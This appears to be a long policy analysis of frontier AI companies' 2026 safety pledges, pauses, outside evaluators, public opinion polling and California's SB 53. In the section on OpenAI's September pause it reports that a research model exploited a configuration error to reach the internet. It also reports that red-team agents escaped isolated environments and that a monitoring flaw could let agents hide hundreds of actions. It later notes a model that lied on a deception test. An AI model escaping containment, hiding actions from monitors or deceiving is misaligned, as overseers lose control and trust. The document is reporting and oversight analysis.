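Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the company asking everyone to slow down was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help preserve its lead, which is a good reason not to treat its call for one as a sacrifice. Karpf's objection doesn't explain why OpenAI, which was behind by Karpf's account, agreed so quickly, but agreeing to a slowdown that depends on other companies and governments requires very little of it until they act.

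### OpenAI's September pause

About a week after Altman's endorsement, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a Reuters story, dates the access to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI waited more than two weeks to stop. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that OpenAI's own account gave the date as 20 September. The later date fits an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October.

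This time OpenAI announced the pause while it was happening and gave a rough condition for ending it. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some found weaknesses that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed these weaknesses and blocked its frontier training from accessing the internet. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult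 route.

OpenAI gave this account on 23 October, three weeks after it resumed training. The previous day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had published a review of the company's internal monitoring. METR describes the review as three weeks of work by one person from each organisation. The reviewers found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes. The review took place earlier in the year, so it couldn't have established whether it was safe to resume training on 1 October.

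### What became of the evaluator pledge

On 15 October, about a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories.

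METR may say publicly whether it thinks those removals were justified, but not what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. One difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator.

Other evaluators have much less freedom. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. But Anthropic is paying for that work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter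 that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture wouldn't meet that standard because of its joint business group with Anthropic.

It is too early to tell how much difference METR's new access makes. By 5 November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but it had already been reviewing such reports for about a year. Stronger evidence that the access matters would be a finding that Anthropic didn't want published, or confirmation that a training run had stopped when Anthropic said it had.

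OpenAI took longer, and in October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

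Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute matters because an evaluator inside a company learns a great deal from staff who are willing to talk, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to talk. At about the same time, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

Much of this also fell short of what either chief executive had called for in September. Evaluators can check a company's claims without slowing it down, and Channel NewsAsia noted that companies were promoting evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. Altman had endorsed both pacing and evaluators, but his only specific promise was about evaluators.

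### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes provisions on internal controls and outside auditors. None of the reported provisions limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Zuckerberg could sign without changing his mind about a slowdown.

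Accounts differ on how firm the promise about auditors was. Tom's Guide says the companies committed to independent external auditors, while CNBC reports that Trump only encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". No company appears to have publicly named an auditor appointed specifically under the accord. Anthropic could probably count METR as its auditor, but that arrangement came from a pledge it made before the signing.

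### Did anyone slow down because a rival had?

No developer has said that it paused because a rival did. The closest case is Anthropic, which looked for problems in its own tests because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three incidents and then paused some of its work. Anthropic might well have acted the same way if OpenAI had made the disclosure but kept training.

A disclosure can influence even a rival that does not want to cooperate, because it may reveal a weakness the two companies share. A pause gives the rival much less reason to act. Even if the rival believes the other company has stopped, it may use the time to catch up.

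The record doesn't show that rivals took advantage of the pauses, though they could have done so without telling anyone. It also suggests that a company can pause briefly and partially without losing its position. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president called the model a "generational leap". Anthropic had moved many of its engineers to other work in the spring, and in September, by Karpf's account, it was leading the race. Nobody knows how much further ahead either company would have been without the interruptions.

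This counts against the claim that a company that pauses alone only helps its rivals, at least for pauses of a few weeks. It is little evidence about the case that worried Karnofsky, in which meeting Anthropic's old security standards might have required a pause of years. A company can make up two weeks with more chips or a good idea, but after a year its customers and many of its best researchers may have left.

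Amodei also thinks a developer can influence its rivals by setting an example. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think it will help them get the job. He also points out that Anthropic's effort to stay at the frontier encourages others to race.

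The evaluator pledge fits Amodei's account fairly well, since his main rival copied it within a day, but copying it required little sacrifice. Recruits may be able to persuade a company to give METR six desks, but would find it harder to persuade it to give up a year of progress.

### Pauses that companies had to make

Most of these pauses followed security failures, which makes them weak evidence of what a developer would do by choice. After the July attack, OpenAI had to find out how its agents had compromised its own research systems. If it had kept training without doing so, it might have caused another break-in and faced lawsuits or worse. If those risks outweighed the losses from pausing, OpenAI would have stopped even if it had no interest in keeping promises and no reputation to protect. Its pause therefore doesn't show that it would stop training over a failed safety test alone.

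The incidents also make it hard to tell whether the companies were cooperating or paused together by coincidence. OpenAI and Anthropic were training similar agents and found similar failures within weeks of each other, so they would probably have paused at about the same time even if neither cared what the other did. They could also expect to resume once they had fixed the failures. A voluntary pause over a more general danger might have no clear end, and a rival would have more to gain by continuing.

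Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is a better test, because no incident forced it and rivals had until January to respond. Rivals could postpone a comparable run of their own or bring one forward.

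## How the public and governments respond to company promises

Rival developers study one another's announcements closely, but most people hear about AI companies' promises only through the news, if at all. Losing public trust can hurt a company only if people trusted it to begin with and notice when it breaks a promise. Governments can punish a company more directly. California, for example, can now fine a developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework.

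### How much people trust AI companies

In May 2025, 3% of the 3,007 American adults Gallup surveyed said they trusted businesses "a lot" to use AI responsibly, and 28% said "some" (Gallup, 2025). The combined share of 31% was up from 21% in 2023, but it fell to 27% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, this share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

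The word "businesses" covers banks and supermarkets as well as AI developers. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) includes a more relevant question, which is about confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of the 5,119 adults surveyed had little or no such confidence. A larger share, 67%, had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

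People still seem to trust the government's judgement more than a company's. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, though the two were in a public dispute over a new model at the time. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults about regulations that AI companies had themselves proposed. In that survey, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and a third weren't sure.

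Politics also affects these numbers. The Washington Times (2026) reported from a poll on corporate reputations that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable views of them while Republicans had become more positive. Gallup, however, found that Republicans' trust in businesses fell more than other groups' over the past year. Trust can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to whether companies keep their promises.

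### Polls that just missed a promise

Nobody seems to have asked the public the same question about trust shortly before and shortly after a company made or broke a safety promise. Two polls happened to end within a day of such an event. YouGov polled 1,001 Americans from 18 to 21 July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI. The Biden administration announced the first White House commitments on the last day of that poll. Pew finished a survey on 23 February 2026, the day before Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. Either poll would have been a useful baseline if someone had repeated it a few weeks later.

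The best-timed poll was by Reuters and Ipsos, which questioned 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September 2026, after Amodei's call for a slowdown that month. In it, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, so the public notices some company statements. But 73% worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Without an earlier answer to the same question, we can't tell whether the calls reassured people or alarmed them. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but a change that small could easily be chance.

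Other polls that autumn suggest that people want outsiders to check AI companies' work. In a Quinnipiac University poll published after the White House accord, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, according to El Balad's *استطلاع*, a report in Arabic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for managing AI. The Associated Press poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* found that about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

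### Government rules or company rules

In polls that offer the choice, people usually prefer government rules to company rules by a wide margin. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns on the issue, but other pollsters have also found strong support for regulation.

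The preference looks much weaker when people have to weigh it against other things. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025, in which 14,239 adults in seven countries compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI and chose between them. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

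Putting safety ahead of innovation made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win. Giving authority to governments instead of firms added only about 3 points. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between governments and firms, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms. Many people may therefore accept rules made by companies if they believe those rules put safety first. But the proposals included no information about whether companies had kept earlier promises, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a broken promise would change anyone's mind.

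Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted technology firms were about as likely as others to support regulation, while people who considered AI risky were more likely to. Similarly, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that the link between trust in companies and support for stronger regulation faded after accounting for how risky people thought AI was. These are correlations, but they suggest that a promise would reduce demand for regulation mainly by making AI seem less dangerous. Frontier safety promises may instead make AI seem more dangerous, because a company that promises to stop if its model could help someone build a biological weapon is also telling people that its model might one day be able to.

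### When voluntary action heads off a law

Better experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can avoid strict laws by making modest improvements voluntarily. In experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

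The results for activists and officials matter most, because activists campaign for laws and officials help make them. If the same holds for AI, joint pledges such as the Seoul commitments should do more to prevent regulation than a policy one company adopts alone. The results also give some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint that Anthropic promoted voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict rules.

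But pollution is more familiar than the risks of frontier AI and usually easier to measure, so people may find it easier to judge whether a voluntary pollution programme is good enough. The experiments also tested reactions to companies' efforts, not to news that companies had later abandoned them. Support for AI regulation has grown alongside the companies' promises. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 percentage points more than in a similar poll a year earlier. Between the two polls, sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. Support might have grown faster without the commitments, but they clearly didn't satisfy most people.

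No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment on AI, though it would be fairly simple. Researchers could tell one group that a developer had promised certain safeguards, tell a second that it had made the promise and then rewritten it, tell a third nothing, and ask all three whether the law should require those safeguards.

### What happened to companies that missed climate targets

Companies in many industries have set public climate targets with deadlines. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They counted only targets that lasted more than three years and covered most of a company's own emissions or those from the energy it bought. They classed a target as "disappeared" if the company had not disclosed the result by 2021.

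| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release | Received media coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

More than three times as many targets disappeared as openly failed. When 2020 came, Finnair didn't mention its target in its financial statements and had two new ones instead, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some companies had replaced their old targets with more ambitious ones, so a missing target doesn't always mean a company was hiding a failure. But the researchers could use reported emissions to work out the results for companies with absolute targets, and 63% of those would have failed. The pandemic doesn't explain many of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

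Missing the targets had almost no visible consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices or trading volumes in the days around the news, no significant worsening in the tone of media coverage or in environmental ratings, and no significant rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet companies' media coverage and ratings had improved when they announced the targets.

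Only 16 of the 88 companies that missed their targets said so plainly in their sustainability reports, and the only three that journalists covered were among those 16. Two of the three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, appeared in headlines about their failures. Over the following ten days their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are far too few to prove that the headlines caused this, but their cases suggest that a missed target can hurt a company when people hear about it.

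The developer in the earlier example would give up as much as 90 to keep its promise if outsiders were certain to notice a breach, but only about 3 if they noticed three of every 88 breaches.

AI safety promises probably get closer attention, because there are far fewer of them and a small group of researchers and watchdogs reads every revision. Critics noticed immediately when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, but most of them were not its customers. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July, more than three times its level around the time of the change. Anthropic might have grown faster if it had kept the promise, but any loss of business was small compared with that growth. Companies that did little to fulfil the White House commitments don't seem to have suffered for it either,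 even after Wang and colleagues published the companies' scores.

The climate study also suggests that Anthropic takes a risk by publishing its own shortfalls. If journalists mainly write about the failures that companies admit, a developer that reports dropping a goal may get worse coverage than one that never mentions the goal again. Watchdogs could avoid this by keeping their own list of due dates and asking every company what happened.

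### How company frameworks became law

Governments have responded to the promises partly by writing them into law. Williams and Freund describe the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out the AI Act's requirements in more detail.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophes, by which the law means incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage to property. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make misleading statements about whether it has. The law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. New York's law,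 which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish and follow a framework. Companies that sign the European code take on similar duties.

Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, that lawmakers could pass legislation only by working with the industry's existing approach. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, summarises SB 53 as requiring companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. A company may change its plan but may not violate it.

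This supports both sides of the earlier argument about Anthropic's motives. Governments adopted the general approach, as Thomas said the company had hoped, but they mostly let companies decide what the rules should require, which critics of voluntary promises had feared.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore possibly the law.

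OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. It also admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

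OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Unlike Anthropic's policy at the time, OpenAI's reading gave the model the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) nevertheless advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Long-running tasks aren't necessarily the same as long-range autonomy, but the two descriptions are hard to reconcile without a clear definition.

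Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the framework ambiguous, and neither did Mowshowitz or Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is the strongest part of the complaint because it holds even if OpenAI is right about the rule's intended meaning. If a company waits until a release to interpret its own rule, it can choose whichever interpretation allows the release.

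The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the model appears to have become public since. The state may have investigated and agreed with OpenAI, or never opened a case. Companies and their critics will keep disagreeing about what these promises legally require until an official or a court interprets a framework.

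### Clear rules and vague ones

Another case that Gallagher describes shows how the wording of a promise affects what outsiders can prove. In August 2025, xAI's framework set an unusually clear limit by saying the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Anyone could see that the score exceeded the limit, so xAI had to defend its decision in public. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

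Google's rule was looser. Its framework calls for new safety evaluations after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for difficult problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had done more. That increase seems clearly "material", but Google's framework set no numerical threshold for new evaluations.

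These cases might lead developers to avoid numbers in their promises. SB 53 could give them another reason to do so, because a precise promise is now easier to use in a lawsuit.

### What legal force does to a promise

Making a promise enforceable gives a company more reason to keep it, but the maximum fine under SB 53 is only $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic was earning nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million in under half an hour. An investigation could matter more than the fine, because officials may be able to demand internal records that watchdogs can't see, and an official finding that a company lied about safety would probably worry its business customers.

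Making promises legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict safeguard would prevent 10 units of harm and a company has a 50% chance of keeping an unenforceable promise to build it. The promise then prevents 5 units on average. If a law raises the chance of compliance to 90% but the company responds by promising a weaker safeguard that would prevent only 4 units, the average falls to 3.6, even though the company keeps its promises more often. At that compliance rate, the law helps only if the new safeguard would prevent more than about 5.6 units.

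The climate study has some evidence of this second effect. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, companies met fewer of their targets, and more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, they suggest, companies elsewhere may have reported their successes less accurately.

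Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the clearest example in AI. The company endorsed the bill, but just before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. According to Gallagher, whose organisation criticises the company, the compliance framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

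Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate from Anthropic's legal framework had a limited effect. SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks, so Anthropic could still have dropped its pause commitment in February if the policy had been its legal framework. The commitment would have had legal force for less than two months. But in that time the company would have risked an investigation if it had broken any of the policy's detailed rules, and it would have had to consider the law each time it revised them.

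Keeping two documents is defensible. If every detail had legal force, Anthropic might have faced a complaint even over an evaluation that finished three days late, and its lawyers would then have wanted to remove most of the details. A voluntary policy lets the company publish ambitious goals and admit when it misses them. The drawback is that readers who know SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks may wrongly assume that the law covers everything in the detailed policy.

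OpenAI's experience could encourage other developers to copy Anthropic. The Midas Project based its legal complaint on the detailed safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and would have had little to complain about if the framework had attached no safeguards to its risk levels. But companies also have other reasons to loosen their promises. In April 2025, before California had passed the law, OpenAI gave itself permission to respond to a rival's high-risk release.

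Legislators could limit this effect by setting minimum requirements, so that a company can't reduce its legal duties by writing less. Gallagher compares this with accounting, where public companies don't write the standards their auditors use. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which the government would set the outcomes and license private bodies to develop ways of achieving them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to know the best standards. His objection is more persuasive against detailed technical rules than against requiring every company to state in its framework what it will do when a model crosses one of the company's own thresholds.

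In March 2026, the White House instead recommended legislation that would override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level. Few voters seem to want this. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% wanted to stop states from making their own AI rules. Half thought states should be free to make them until there is a federal law, and another 20% thought states should keep that freedom permanently.
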